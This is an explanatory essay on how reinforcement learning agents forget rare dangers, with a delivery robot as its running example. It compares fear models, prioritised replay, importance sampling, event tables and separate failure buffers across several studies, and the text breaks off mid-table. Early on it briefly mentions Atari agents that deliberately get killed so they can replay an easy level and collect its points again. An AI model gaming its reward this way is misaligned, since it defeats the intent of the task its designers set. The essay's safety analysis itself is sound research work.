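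The result was different in Seaquest, where the player dives, shoots fish and has to surface for oxygen. The agent with fear scored significantly more points than the plain DQN but lost lives at about the same rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have reached a strategy in which dying more often earns more points. *Trial without Error* describes such a strategy in another Atari game, Road Runner, where agents get themselves killed at a precise moment so that they can repeat an easy level and collect its points again. A fear factor of 0.5 may also have been too small to outweigh the points available in Seaquest.

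The Atari games are weak evidence about memory. In Freeway, the agent without fear never learned to cross, so it had no skill to forget, and fear helped by speeding up learning. Lipton and colleagues do not describe an agent in any of the three games that learned to avoid a danger, forgot how, and then relearned it, as the DQN did on Adventure Seeker.

### Does fear change the best policy?

An extra penalty could make an agent safe but useless. A robot with a strong enough fear of parked cars would never leave the depot. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this cost. Write η(π) for the average reward per step that a policy π earns, and η_F(π) for the same average after subtracting the fear penalty. Let π* be the best policy without the penalty and π_F the best policy with it. If π* spends a share ε of its time in the danger zone, then

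η(π_F) ≥ η_F(π_F) ≥ η_F(π*) ≥ η(π*) − λε.

The first inequality holds because the penalty can only lower a policy's average. The second holds because π_F is by definition the best policy once the penalty applies. The third holds because the penalty on π* is at most λ per step and applies only during the share ε of steps that π* spends in danger. So π_F loses at most λε per step compared with π*. If π* never enters the danger zone, ε is zero and the fear causes no loss, and in that sense the best policy doesn't change.

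The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on the fear factor, λ, and the fraction of time spent in danger, ε. With the Atari fear factor of 0.5 and 1% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. Adventure Seeker used a fear factor of 40, so the same 1% allows a loss of 0.4 per turn, in a game that never pays more than 1. At 2.5%, the bound allows the agent to lose all of its reward. The best place to stand in Adventure Seeker is as close to the edge as the noise permits, so ε may not be negligible there. A robot that has to pass parked cars on most of its trips would have a similar problem if its danger zone covered every gap between them.

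The simple bound also assumes that the fear model is right. A second theorem allows for mistakes, and relies on a limit for the fear model's average error:

3200 (VC + log(1/δ)) / N.

Here N is the number of labelled states, δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails, and VC (the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. For a model with a VC dimension of 1,000 and δ at 5%, the limit drops below 1, the worst possible error, only after about 3.2 million labelled states. Real fear models may do much better, but evidence of that has to come from experiments rather than the theorem.

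The labelled states must also come from those the agent currently visits, which change as it learns. Lipton and colleagues account for this change in an appendix by adding a term that grows with its size. The danger list raises a related problem because it permanently keeps states from when the agent was least skilled and almost any position could lead to a fall within 20 steps. A skilled agent may be safe in many of those states.

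The theorems don't address forgetting, which is the central problem. They describe the best policy under the altered rewards, but a network in training may not find that policy, or may find it and drift away. On Adventure Seeker, the plain DQN came close to an optimal policy early in training and then moved away from it. The evidence that agents with fear stay near their optimal policies is experimental, and the clearest support comes from two toy tasks.

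### Would it be enough to replay the failures?

Lipton and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy than a separate fear model, which was to keep the examples of catastrophes and train the DQN on them more often. This should help if agents forget catastrophes because the examples disappear from training. The researchers report in a sentence or two that it did not improve on the plain DQN, and conclude that the notion of a danger zone seems to be necessary.

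They give no figures for this comparison and don't say how often the program drew the catastrophic states, how many runs they made or how many settings they tried. The remark is worth taking seriously, but it is weak evidence for a general conclusion about replay.

It also fits poorly with their own diagnosis, because if a lack of dangerous examples causes the forgetting, putting them back should help at least somewhat. They may have put back too little. A record of the moment the pole falls teaches the network about a state in which it is too late to act. To act in time, the agent needs low estimates for moves about 20 steps earlier, and temporal-difference learning passes low estimates back one step at a time, through the records in between. If the program replays the last step often and the others rarely, the low estimates may never reach those earlier moves. Panahi and colleagues saw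 estimates go wrong in a similar way when they trained a pinball network on isolated records. The fear model avoids the problem because it labels all 20 states directly.

Alternatively, the DQN may have been unstable for reasons largely unrelated to missing examples, and the fear penalty may have overpowered that instability. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could replay all 20 steps leading up to each failure at several different rates. If the falls stopped, missing examples would be the more likely cause, and the agent might not need a second network.

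## Is it enough to replay surprising or costly events more often?

Replaying surprising events more often can help an agent learn about a rare danger, but it does little to preserve the lesson afterwards. Lipton and colleagues remarked, without giving figures, that extra training on failures had not helped their agents. There is much more evidence on prioritised replay, which trains the agent more often on some stored records, usually those with a large TD error.

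### How prioritised replay works

Tom Schaul and three colleagues at Google DeepMind described the method in *Prioritized Experience Replay*. They wanted agents to learn faster, and their opening example is a rare success rather than a rare danger. In a task called Blind Cliffwalk, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. It earns a reward of 1 for n correct choices in a row, and any mistake ends the episode. When n is 10, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, so the one useful record is stored among many nearly identical failures. When a program with perfect hindsight always picked the most useful record, the agent learned exponentially faster than with uniform sampling.

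Real programs don't have perfect hindsight, so Schaul and colleagues use the size of the TD error as a rough measure of how much the agent can still learn from a record. Each time the agent trains on record i, the program sets the record's priority to

p_i = |δ_i| + ε,

where δ_i is the TD error and ε is a small constant that keeps every priority above zero. A new record has no known error yet, so it enters at the highest priority so far. The chance of drawing record i is

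P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α.

The exponent α controls how strongly a record's priority affects its chance of being replayed. At 0, every record has the same chance, and at 1, the chance is proportional to the priority. For the Atari games, Schaul and colleagues chose 0.6. They also tried a version that sorts the records by TD error and sets each priority to 1 divided by the record's rank.

Frequent drawing has a side effect. The network trains as if the surprising events were more common than they are, which, as *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) also notes, biases its value estimates. The program therefore multiplies each record's update by an importance weight,

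w_i = (1 / (N P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of records in the buffer, and then divides all the weights by the largest one. At β = 0 there is no correction, and at β = 1 the correction is complete. In the Atari experiments β started at 0.4 and rose to 1 by the end of training, because Schaul and colleagues expected the bias to matter most near the end.

### One dangerous record among 1,000

Suppose a buffer holds 999 ordinary records, each with a TD error of 0.5, and one record of the child between the parked cars, with an error of 50. With α at 0.6, the child's record is 100^0.6, or about 16, times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one. The table shows how that chance changes as the robot learns, assuming minibatches of 32 and no change in the other errors.

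| Sampling rule | TD error on the child's record | Chance per draw | Average wait between draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any | 0.10% | 31 minibatches |
| Prioritised, danger still new | 50 | 1.56% | 2 minibatches |
| Prioritised, danger as familiar as the rest | 0.5 | 0.10% | 31 minibatches |
| Prioritised, danger well learned | 0.05 | 0.025% | 124 minibatches |

While the danger is new, the robot trains on the child's record in about every second minibatch instead of every thirty-first. The importance weights reduce this advantage. With β at 0.4, each draw of the record counts a third as much as a draw of an ordinary record, so the record has about five times the influence it would have under uniform sampling. With β at 1, each draw counts a sixteenth as much, which cancels the sixteenfold increase in draws and leaves the record with the influence of one record in 1,000, the same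 as under uniform sampling.

A full correction therefore restores the frequency weighting that prioritised replay seemed to remove. Training may finish sooner, but its target estimates are the same as with uniform sampling. If engineers leave the correction out, the robot will act as if children ran out more often than they do. That may be reasonable for a rare danger, though it makes the robot slower.

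A small test by Schaul and colleagues suggests that uncorrected sampling can help a network learn rare cases. They removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard collection of handwritten digits and left the test images unchanged. A network that trained more on its errors, with α at 1 and β at 0, made fewer mistakes than one that sampled uniformly. It did nearly as well as a network set to give each rare digit 100 times as much weight. But the test did not measure whether this sampling helps a network keep rare cases, because the remaining rare images stayed in the training set throughout.

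### Does it help agents learn?

On Atari, prioritised replay raised the DQN's score in 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. With Double DQN, a stronger version of the agent, the median over 57 games rose from 111% to 128%, and learning was about twice as fast.

Ten years later, uniform sampling is still the norm. Panahi and colleagues refer to the "limited success" of prioritised replay, and three of the ten popular reinforcement-learning programs that Fujita lists don't offer it.

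Recent comparisons are mixed. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) tested prioritised replay on Cart-Pole, one of the tasks on which Lipton's agents kept failing. The agent learned in slightly fewer episodes but performed no better in the end than with uniform replay, and in some settings it did much worse. Training took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), prioritised replay raised the success rate from 20% to 76% in a grid game where the agent must find a key and open a door, and from 44% to 62% in a second task. Each success rate comes from five runs.

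*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) offers an explanation for such differences. Choosing carefully which records to replay matters most when the agent collects data much faster than it can train on it. If the agent reuses each record many times, uniform replay remains competitive.

A fleet of delivery robots could easily be short of training time. If 3,000 robots each send ten records a second to one buffer, 30,000 records arrive every second. A computer that makes 100 training updates a second, with 32 records in each, draws only about one record for every nine that arrive. Under uniform sampling, the network would probably never train on a given record of a child. Giving that record a high priority would help, provided that it has a high TD error once the network processes it. But all these studies measure how well agents learn a task, and none tests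 whether an agent keeps avoiding a danger after learning to avoid it.

### A learned danger loses its priority

Once the robot predicts the danger well, prioritised replay trains on the child's record less often than uniform replay would, and only a quarter as often in the example above. The rank-based version has the same problem. With the α of 0.7 that Schaul and colleagues chose for that version, the child's record gets 4.2% of the draws when it ranks first among 1,000 and 0.03% when it ranks last.

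If the errors in a buffer of one million records are in the same proportions as in the example, the program draws a record of a danger the agent has already learned about twice before deleting it, instead of the eight times it would under uniform replay. The chance that it never draws the record is roughly 1 in 7. Fujita's method reduces this randomness by temporarily blocking records that the program has drawn more often than expected from their priorities. This makes the number of draws more predictable but doesn't raise the average.

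The program recalculates a record's TD error only when it draws that record, because checking a million records after every update would take too long. If the weights drift and the robot starts to give gaps between parked cars a high value, the TD error on the child's record goes up. That should raise the record's priority, but the record keeps its old, low priority until the program next draws it. In the million-record example, the program draws it about once every 124,000 updates on average, and the robot may act on the bad estimate in the meantime. In an appendix, Schaul and colleagues suggest a bonus for records that the program hasn't drawn for a while, which would guarantee an occasional check.

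Noise leaves even fewer draws for the record of the child. Suppose the robot is equally likely to lose nothing or two points at a traffic light. The best estimate is a loss of one point, which is always wrong by one point, so records of that light keep a TD error of 1 however long the robot trains. With α at 0.6, the program draws each of them about six times as often as the record of the child, whose error has fallen to 0.05. Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rewards mislead the method. They tried ranking records by how much the error had changed since the last draw, which should filter out noise that the agent can't learn to predict. In early experiments this worked no better than the plain TD error, but they point out that the tasks they had studied contained very little randomness.

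Priority also has no effect on deletion in the usual version. Schaul and colleagues deliberately did not change which experiences the buffer kept, so it still deleted the oldest first. The delivery robot's near miss would disappear after about 55 trips, and its priority would only affect how often the robot trained on it before then.

### Choosing what to keep

A program can also use priorities to decide which records to keep. Bu and Chang did this in *Double Prioritized State Recycled Experience Replay* (2020) and reported higher scores than ordinary prioritised replay on many Atari games. This could backfire for rare dangers, because a low TD error can mean either that a record is redundant, like the ten-thousandth picture of an empty pavement, or that the agent has learned something important from it. A program that deletes the records with the lowest errors will delete those of well-learned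 dangers among the first.

Isele and Cosgun tested this idea and three alternatives on a simulated car that learned five manoeuvres at junctions, one after another, with 10,000 training experiences for each. The car remembered all five with unlimited storage, but forgot earlier ones with a first-in, first-out buffer of 1,000 experiences. They then added a long-term memory that kept either the experiences with the largest TD errors or those selected by one of the three rules described earlier: the reservoir's random sampling, the coverage rule, or keeping the largest rewards and penalties.

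Keeping the experiences with the largest TD errors did not stop the forgetting. Isele and Cosgun think this is because large errors show what the network has not learned, which helps improve it but is a poor record of what it already knows. Keeping the experiences with the smallest errors didn't work well either. Of the other three rules, only the random sample and the coverage rule prevented forgetting.

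Isele and Cosgun conclude that keeping a random sample was the best rule in every domain they tested. Its lead was slight in the junction task, where the results came from only three runs. The lead was clearer in a grid game in which an agent finds its way between four rooms. The coverage rule did worse than usual on handwritten digits, and they suspect that they chose a poor measure of image similarity. Keeping the largest errors worked fairly well on the digits, so that rule doesn't always fail.

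They make one exception, for tasks that get little training but matter more than others. They base this on the unbalanced experiment described earlier, in which the coverage rule preserved the briefly trained right turns better. But right turns were not more important in that experiment, so it showed only that the coverage rule keeps more of what is uncommon. Someone who cares equally about every trip might still prefer the random sample.

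That exception is the normal situation for rare dangers. The child between the parked cars is the event the system has trained on least and the one where a mistake would do the most harm, so a rule that performs best on average can easily be the wrong one. Right turns in that experiment were also far more common than any real catastrophe is. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 records has only a 1% chance of containing a dangerous one. A coverage rule might well keep the child, because few other records resemble it. But it would also keep the brass band, because it protects unusual events whether or not they are dangerous. On a robot with a camera, the rule would first need a good measure of which pictures are alike.

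### Making dangers common in simulation

An older approach uses a simulator instead of stored records. Engineers make the dangerous event frequent in the simulator and correct for the change afterwards. This technique is called importance sampling, and Jordan Frank, Shie Mannor and Doina Precup proposed it for reinforcement learning with rare events in 2008. For the correction, the program multiplies the result of each simulated event by the event's true probability divided by its simulated probability. The weights in prioritised replay work similarly.

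In the earlier robot example, each trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of meeting the child and losing $5 million, so the expected loss is $50 a trip. If engineers simulate 1,000 trips at the natural rate, there is a 99% chance that no child appears and they estimate the loss as zero. If they instead put a child in half of the trips, each of those trips gets a weight of 1 in 50,000 and contributes $100. The average over 1,000 trips is then about $50, with a typical error of less than $2. They would have to simulate about 100 million trips at the natural rate to get an estimate that precise.

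The correction also returns the danger to its base rate here, but this does no harm if the loss keeps its full size. A cost of $50 a trip far exceeds the five cents that a convenient ramp saves. If the program capped every penalty at 1, as the early Atari program did, the corrected penalty would be 1/100,000 of a point, and the robot would have almost no reason to avoid the danger.

*FIRE* (2022) applies the technique to a program that decides when to back up services running on small servers near their users. When servers fail only at their natural rate, the program may learn that backups aren't worth the storage they use. *FIRE* therefore makes failures more common in the simulator. For each state, it tracks how much failures and ordinary events each contribute to the value estimate, and uses both figures to set how often to simulate a failure there. Fixed limits on the simulated rate ensure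 that training always includes some failures.

The correction works less well for long simulations because a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 100 steps is only 10% less likely in reality than in the simulator, the trip's weight is 0.9^100, or about 1/38,000. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), which uses importance sampling to search for failures in simulated systems, found that some simulations ended up with effectively no weight during learning. It addresses this by narrowing the gap between the largest and smallest weights.

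Importance sampling also requires someone to know about the danger, build it into the simulator and estimate its true rate. Engineers who have never thought about glass bus shelters can't simulate collisions with them more often. Once a near miss has happened, however, they can add it to the simulator, and the robot can practise it indefinitely, regardless of the original record's age or TD error.

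### Ranking experiences by risk

A near miss may not count as surprising in prioritised replay. If the robot stops a few centimetres from the child, nobody is hurt and the reward for that step may be zero. Unless the network has already learned that a child in front of the robot is dangerous, the TD error could also be close to zero. Collisions can also get too little priority. Schaul and colleagues limited every TD error in their Atari agents to between −1 and 1. If that limit applied to the example with 1,000 records, the child's error of 50 would count as 1, and its record would be only 1.5 times as likely to be replayed as an ordinary one, instead of 16 times.

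Two recent driving studies give the learning program a direct measure of danger. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car on 1,300 traffic scenes Waymo recorded in American cities. At each step, the program estimated the probability of a collision with each nearby road user and multiplied it by the likely harm, which depends on the speeds and masses involved. Training limited a risk score that covered everybody in the "ethical" mode and only the car itself in the "selfish" mode. The score was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, so uniform replay seldom drew the records of those spikes.

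Their network predicts future cost as well as future reward, so every record has two TD errors. The priority combines them:

p_i = ω_r |δ_r,i| + ω_c |δ_c,i|,

where r stands for reward, c for cost, and the two weights ω add up to 1. The weights favour whichever error is larger. If the reward error is 0.2 and the cost error is 1, the cost gets five-sixths of the weight and the priority is 0.87, where a plain average would give 0.6. A step can therefore get a high priority because it was unexpectedly risky, even if the car lost no reward.

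Li and Okhrin also trained the same agent without prioritised replay and tested both versions on 75 new scenes. The table gives the average risk to other road users. A lower cost limit means a stricter safety requirement during training.

| Training mode | Cost limit | Risk without prioritised replay | Risk with prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.071 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.088 |
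| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.134 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.154 | 0.099 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.128 | 0.157 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.176 | 0.119 |

The risk was lower with prioritised replay in five of the six comparisons, and fell by more than half under the strictest ethical setting. But the results varied a lot, and in that best case the standard deviations were about as large as the averages, at 0.135 without prioritised replay and 0.074 with it.

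The comparison removes prioritised replay altogether, so it doesn't show whether including the safety cost made the difference. Prioritised replay based on the reward error alone might have done as well. The cost part of the priority is still a TD error, so it shrinks as the network learns to predict a danger, and that danger loses priority just as it does on Atari.

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses a priority that doesn't have to fade in this way. The priority combines the TD error with a risk score and a mark for moments when a human driver took over. The risk score rises when a collision is close, when the car doesn't follow its planned path, or when its laser scanner readings look abnormal. Takeovers get the highest priority, followed by near misses, and uneventful driving keeps a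 small one. The program stores the risk score and the takeover mark with the record, so they stay the same however well the network learns. For a rare danger, this looks better than a priority based only on prediction errors.

The results are weak evidence of whether it works. In the MetaDrive simulator, which Li and Okhrin also used, the system had 0.75 safety violations per test episode, against 0.76 for the best earlier method, and both completed 85% of their trips. In a second simulator, CARLA, it completed 41% of its trips, against 38% for the earlier method, but had more violations, 12.38 against 11.25.

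Wasif and colleagues removed several components one at a time, but they never replaced their replay rule with uniform sampling. Violations rose from 0.75 to 1.02 per episode when they removed the part of the risk score that measures how close a collision is. The risk score also triggers the safety system that brakes or steers for the car, so the extra violations may have come from weaker interventions rather than changes in replay.

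## What changes when failures are kept in a store of their own?

Keeping failures in a separate store changes how long their records last and how often the agent trains on them. Prioritised replay changes only the frequency of training, and its effect fades once the agent predicts the danger well. In a protected store, records of dangerous events don't compete with routine experience for space, and the agent keeps rehearsing them however familiar they become. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues already worked this way, keeping a permanent list of danger states.

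In the usual design, an admission test determines whether an event goes into the store. The store has its own capacity and its own rule for deleting records, and it supplies a fixed share of every training batch.

### One reserved place in every batch

Suppose the delivery robot's program fills one of the 32 places in each minibatch from the protected store and the other 31 from the ordinary buffer. The table shows the average time between draws of a dangerous record.

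| Dangerous steps in recent experience | Uniform sampling | One reserved place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 31 minibatches | 1 minibatch |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3,125 minibatches | 1 minibatch |
| 1 in 10 million | 312,500 minibatches | 1 minibatch |

The average loss that training reduces becomes

L(θ) = (1 − η) L_ordinary(θ) + η L_danger(θ),

where η is the reserved share, here 1/32. Under uniform sampling, the weight on danger was its frequency in the buffer. Now an engineer sets the weight, and it stays the same whether the robot last met a child yesterday or a year ago.

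With a separate store, routine experience also no longer pushes out records of danger. The ordinary buffer drops a record after about 55 trips, while a first-in, first-out protected store drops one only when newer dangerous events need the space. If each near miss produces 30 records and the store holds 10,000, it has room for 333 near misses. At one near miss per 100,000 trips, the first would stay in the store for more than 33 million trips. If the robot learns to avoid the danger altogether, no new records replace the old ones.

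The drawback is repetition. After one near miss, the store holds only 30 records. Over 250,000 updates, the program would train on each of them more than 8,000 times, compared with about eight times in an ordinary buffer. The network might memorise those 30 pictures without learning what children between parked cars have in common.

### Sony's event tables

In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) built a separate store for a car-racing agent. A lap takes the agent more than a thousand steps, and an important event such as passing another car may last only a few.

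For each kind of event, an engineer writes a condition ("the car is close behind another car") and chooses how many of the preceding steps to save. Whenever the condition becomes true, the program copies the event and those steps into a table for that kind of event. Every step also goes into a default table, which works like an ordinary replay buffer. Each table deletes its oldest records first and supplies a fixed fraction of every training batch.

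The table needs the earlier steps because temporal-difference learning passes the value of the event back through them. The program still draws the steps individually, so that a batch doesn't fill up with near-identical neighbours.

Some earlier methods also kept steps that brought a reward or penalty in separate tables, but without the steps that led to them. Kompella and colleagues compared the approaches in a grid game with spikes, lava and locked doors. A table that held only the final, rewarded step did worse than a set of tables that stored intermediate events, each with the 50 steps before it. It still did worse when longer histories were added to the final step. This fits one explanation for why Lipton and colleagues saw no benefit from replaying failures, which is that they replayed too little of what came before. But the task in the grid game was to reach a goal rather than avoid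 a danger.

Event tables can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose a child runs out from a gap between parked cars once in every 100,000 times the agent passes one. In the table for children, a child runs out every time, so the extra training makes the agent overestimate the danger of every gap. Kompella and colleagues derive a correction for steps that only sometimes lead to the event. The exact correction keeps the extra rehearsal of steps that always lead to the event, whereas a full correction in prioritised replay cancels it. A simpler version for continuous states corrects more aggressively, and they warn that it might slow learning. In their own mildly random tasks, they relied on longer histories, which bring more of the harmless outcomes into the table.

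### What the theorem covers

Kompella and colleagues also prove that event tables can speed up learning. Let N be the number of samples the agent needs for a nearly optimal solution with one ordinary buffer, and N_E the number it needs with event tables. With at least a chosen probability,

N_E ≤ (1 − η)^(2m) N,

provided that every history length τ satisfies

τ ≤ (1 − η)^m / ((m + 1) n μ).

Here η is the total share of each batch from event tables, n is the number of tables, and m is a whole number. The quantity μ is small when the best policy visits the event states much more often than the data-collecting policy does. With two tables that supply half of each batch, and m = 1, the agent needs at most a quarter as many samples. For histories of 200 steps, this requires μ to be at most 0.000625.

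The theorem therefore applies to events that lie on the way to success. Dangers are the reverse, because a good policy visits them less often than a beginner's does. The proof also assumes a fixed policy for collecting data and a table that stores each value separately, and with such a table the agent wouldn't forget a danger it had stopped visiting anyway. Kompella and colleagues suggest tables for heavily penalised states only "outside of the core theory", as a way to stop neural networks from forgetting them, so the case for protecting dangers this way rests on their experiments.

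### The racing agent that forgot the edge of the track

One of these experiments used the grid game with spikes. The agent always began training episodes in the same corner. At regular intervals, Kompella and colleagues tested it from a slightly different square, where the habits it had learned from the corner were less useful for avoiding the nearby spikes. Over 30 runs, agents with uniform replay learned to finish from the new square and later lost the ability. So did agents with prioritised replay, as one would expect if a danger loses its priority once the agent has learned it. Agents with event tables kept improving. A table for spikes supplied a tenth of each of their batches, but they also had five other tables, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spike table.

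A more realistic test took place in *Gran Turismo Sport*, a PlayStation racing simulator. The agent drove a Porsche 911 alone around a track of nearly 6 kilometres, with a reward for progress and a penalty for leaving the course. As it improved, it left the course so seldom that the penalty almost vanished from its experience. With uniform replay, its behaviour then alternated. It stayed on the track for several rounds of training, began to cut corners and run off, and then learned to stay on again. Sony AI, Sony's research division, says that agents in this position forget how to deal with deviations from their ideal line and become fragile.

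The ordinary buffer held 10 million records. But the training system ran about 400 simulated cars at once, each recording ten steps a second, so the buffer covered only about 42 minutes.

Kompella and colleagues added a table for records of cars leaving the track. Whenever a car had gone off and then stayed back on the course for two seconds, the program saved the preceding seven seconds to capture the whole excursion. The table took up 1% of the capacity and supplied 1% of each batch, or about ten of its 1,024 records.

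After the first 1,000 rounds of training, 88.9% of the policies tested with the table drove without a penalty, compared with 74.7% under uniform replay. The worst run with the table went off course in 18.0% of tests, while the best run without it did so in 21.0%. Laps with the table were about 0.15 seconds slower, on a lap of nearly two minutes. In a second set of five runs, with a shorter history and a one-second condition, a similar share of policies (86.9%) drove without a penalty.

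This study came closer to a large-scale repeat of Adventure Seeker than the continual-learning studies described earlier did. The networks had four layers of 2,048 units, and their input included hundreds of measurements. The agent repeatedly learned to avoid crossing an edge and then stopped avoiding it. Reserving a tiny share for failures more than halved their number, although one policy in nine still left the track.

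Two details limit how much of this method a delivery robot could use. The program stored an excursion only after the car had returned to the track, so one that ended in a wreck wouldn't enter the table. And to prevent early overfitting, the program didn't draw from the table until it held at least 1,024 records. If a near miss produced 30 records, it would have to happen 35 times before the robot rehearsed it. That minimum suits a racing agent that constantly runs off the road while it learns, but it wouldn't work for a store meant for an event that happens once.

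### Safety critics with two buffers

Event tables use stored failures to train the agent itself, while another family of methods uses them to train a safety critic, a model that predicts whether a state or action will lead to a failure. An early example is Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues introduced in 2020. Before the robot starts its task, Recovery RL trains the critic on recorded failures. During the task, a second policy takes over and steers the robot back to safety whenever the predicted risk is too high. This leaves the first policy to learn the task.

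In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) store failures separately so that the critic doesn't forget them as they become rare. They keep an unsafe buffer for steps followed by a failure within a set horizon, and another buffer for steps after which the robot stayed up. They describe the unsafe buffer as a long-term memory and draw 80% of every batch from it, however rarely the robot now falls.

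Ju and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, where the critic feeds a safety filter that makes small corrections to the robot's actions. They trained on flat ground, then tested with random action errors, sudden pushes and uneven terrain. A standard PPO policy collapsed even when action errors were infrequent, although it had been trained with randomly varied physics. A policy with an existing type of learned filter did better. The new method generally did best, and its advantage was clearest when disturbances were frequent. They report these success rates as curves, averaged over several runs.

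They varied the horizon and found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall, though their list of settings gives 5. They also compared two forms of the critic. They did not merge the two buffers or change the 80% share in any experiment, so the unsafe buffer's contribution is unknown.

They compared their critic with SafeFall, another fall predictor. On flat ground, their critic gave warning about 30 steps before a fall, against 12 for SafeFall, and wrongly rated 8.0% of unsafe episodes as safe, against 16.8%. Both predictors have a reported accuracy of about 62%, which is hard to reconcile with error rates that low, so these numbers should be treated with caution. The two also differ in how they label the data and in whether they combine several models, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of storing failures separately.

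The policy is on-policy and has no replay buffer of its own, so it can drift back towards a danger as the Pong agent did. The unsafe buffer protects only the critic's memory of dangers, and the robot depends on the filter to act on that memory.

A heavy share of failures also inflates the critic's estimates. For a plain classifier, the predicted odds of failure are

true odds × [η / (1 − η)] / [f / (1 − f)],

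where η is the share of unsafe records in the batches and f is their share in real experience. With η at 80% and f at 1%, a state with a true failure risk of 1 in 1,000 gets a prediction of about 28%. If failures become ten times rarer and the batches stay the same, that state's prediction rises to 80%. Engineers would have to reset the alarm threshold as the robot improves, or the filter would interfere more and more often. Ju and colleagues give unsafe records less weight the further they are from the fall, which reduces the effect somewhat.

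### Too many failures at the start

Giving failures a fixed share of the training data can also keep them from dominating it. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections*, Dong and Guo (2025) trained simulated cars to cross a junction without traffic lights. At first the cars act almost at random and collide constantly. A risk predictor trained on this experience may rate nearly everything as dangerous, which makes the cars too cautious.

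Dong and Guo store short driving sequences that end in a collision in one buffer and the rest in another, with room for 10,000 each. Every batch of 128 contains 64 from each buffer. With uniform sampling, a batch would contain about 115 collision sequences if 90% of early sequences ended in collisions, but if the rate later fell to 0.1%, only about one batch in eight would include one. The even split avoids both extremes, but it applies only to the risk predictor, whose output becomes part of the reward. The driving policy trains on an ordinary buffer of a million steps.

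In tests, the system had a collision rate of 0.1% and an average wait of 51 seconds per car, compared with 0.19% and 62 seconds for an earlier learning method. A simple first-come, first-served rule had no collisions, but cars waited 199 seconds.

Dong and Guo did not compare the split buffers with a single buffer, so it is unknown whether splitting them cured the timidity. When they removed the predictor, the collision rate rose from 0.061% to 0.068%. When they kept the predictor but removed its extra attention to recent moments, the rate was 0.076%, slightly worse than with no predictor. Differences this small, from three sets of random seeds, could easily be due to chance. The published reward formula adds the predicted risk with a positive weight, which would encourage collisions, so a minus sign is probably missing.

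In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) deliberately create dangerous experiences for a simulated car. A second program learns to disturb the car's sensor readings at the worst possible moments, but only a limited number of times. Attacks are therefore scarce in the data, and a dual replay buffer restores the balance between them and ordinary driving. Wei and colleagues report a collision rate of 3.67% in the standard setting, 46.1% below the baselines. That result is for the whole method, which also trains the car to react similarly with and without the disturbance.

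### A memory that looks for rare situations

All the stores described so far need someone to define a failure or a program to cause one. Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*, tried to find important rare experiences without labels. They introduce the problem with a deer that escapes a predator at a waterhole and must learn from that encounter because it may not survive several more.

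Their method uses the fact that networks learn common images faster than rare ones. The program makes a damaged copy of each image by adding noise and blacking out a rectangle. It then trains the network to give the image and its copy similar internal codes, and different images different codes. For familiar scenes the error soon becomes small. The program keeps a running average of each image's error,

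m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) ℓ_t,

where ℓ_t is the latest error and β sets how slowly the average changes. At regular intervals, it moves the images with the highest averages into an episodic memory, along with the state of the network at that moment.

As it acts, the agent searches this memory for the moments most similar to the present one, blends the network states saved with them, and feeds the result back into its network. A memory of one encounter can therefore influence the next decision without thousands of training updates.

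The tasks involve finding a target object, and some maps and targets come up far more often than others. The table gives median success rates over three runs on the rarest ones. The Labyrinth rows use the same six tasks, with the order of frequency reversed in the second.

| Task | No store | Store | Store and image training | Store, image training and rarest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0% | 25.0% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
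| 3DWorld | 33.3% | 42.6% | 43.0% | 55.6% |
| Labyrinth | 5.0% | 23.1% | 27.5% | 32.2% |
| Labyrinth, reversed | 4.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% | 25.3% |

In Gridworld, all of the improvement on the rarest cases came from having a store, and choosing the rarest images for it added nothing. In 3DWorld, the choice added more than the store itself. The rarest cases in Gridworld were only four combinations, the two rarest objects on the two rarest maps, so a score of 25% probably means that the agent had mastered only one of them. The method is also sensitive to how many stored moments the agent looks up. In a separate comparison, success on rare cases was 0% with 2 or 8 moments, 49.9% with 16 and 24.9% with 32.

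None of these tasks contains a danger. An agent that picks the wrong object only misses a reward. The detector responds to unfamiliar images, so it would store the brass band as readily as the child. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the saved network states reflect what matters for the task, which should keep pure novelty from dominating what is stored. But what matters for the task depends on the reward, and a near miss may not change the reward.

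The store can also lose a dangerous event to newer images that are merely unfamiliar. At each transfer the program adds the least familiar images it has, even if none is very unusual, and once the memory is full they overwrite the oldest entries. A table used only for encounters with children would keep the near miss until another child appeared.

### What each store lets in

A protected store can keep only the memories of danger that pass its admission test. The table applies four tests from these studies, and a fifth described below the table, to two of the imaginary robot's experiences. In one, the robot stops just short of the child, and in the other, it meets the brass band.

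| Design | What gets a record in | Child, stopped in time | Brass band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kompella and colleagues | A condition that an engineer wrote | Only if the condition covers it | No |
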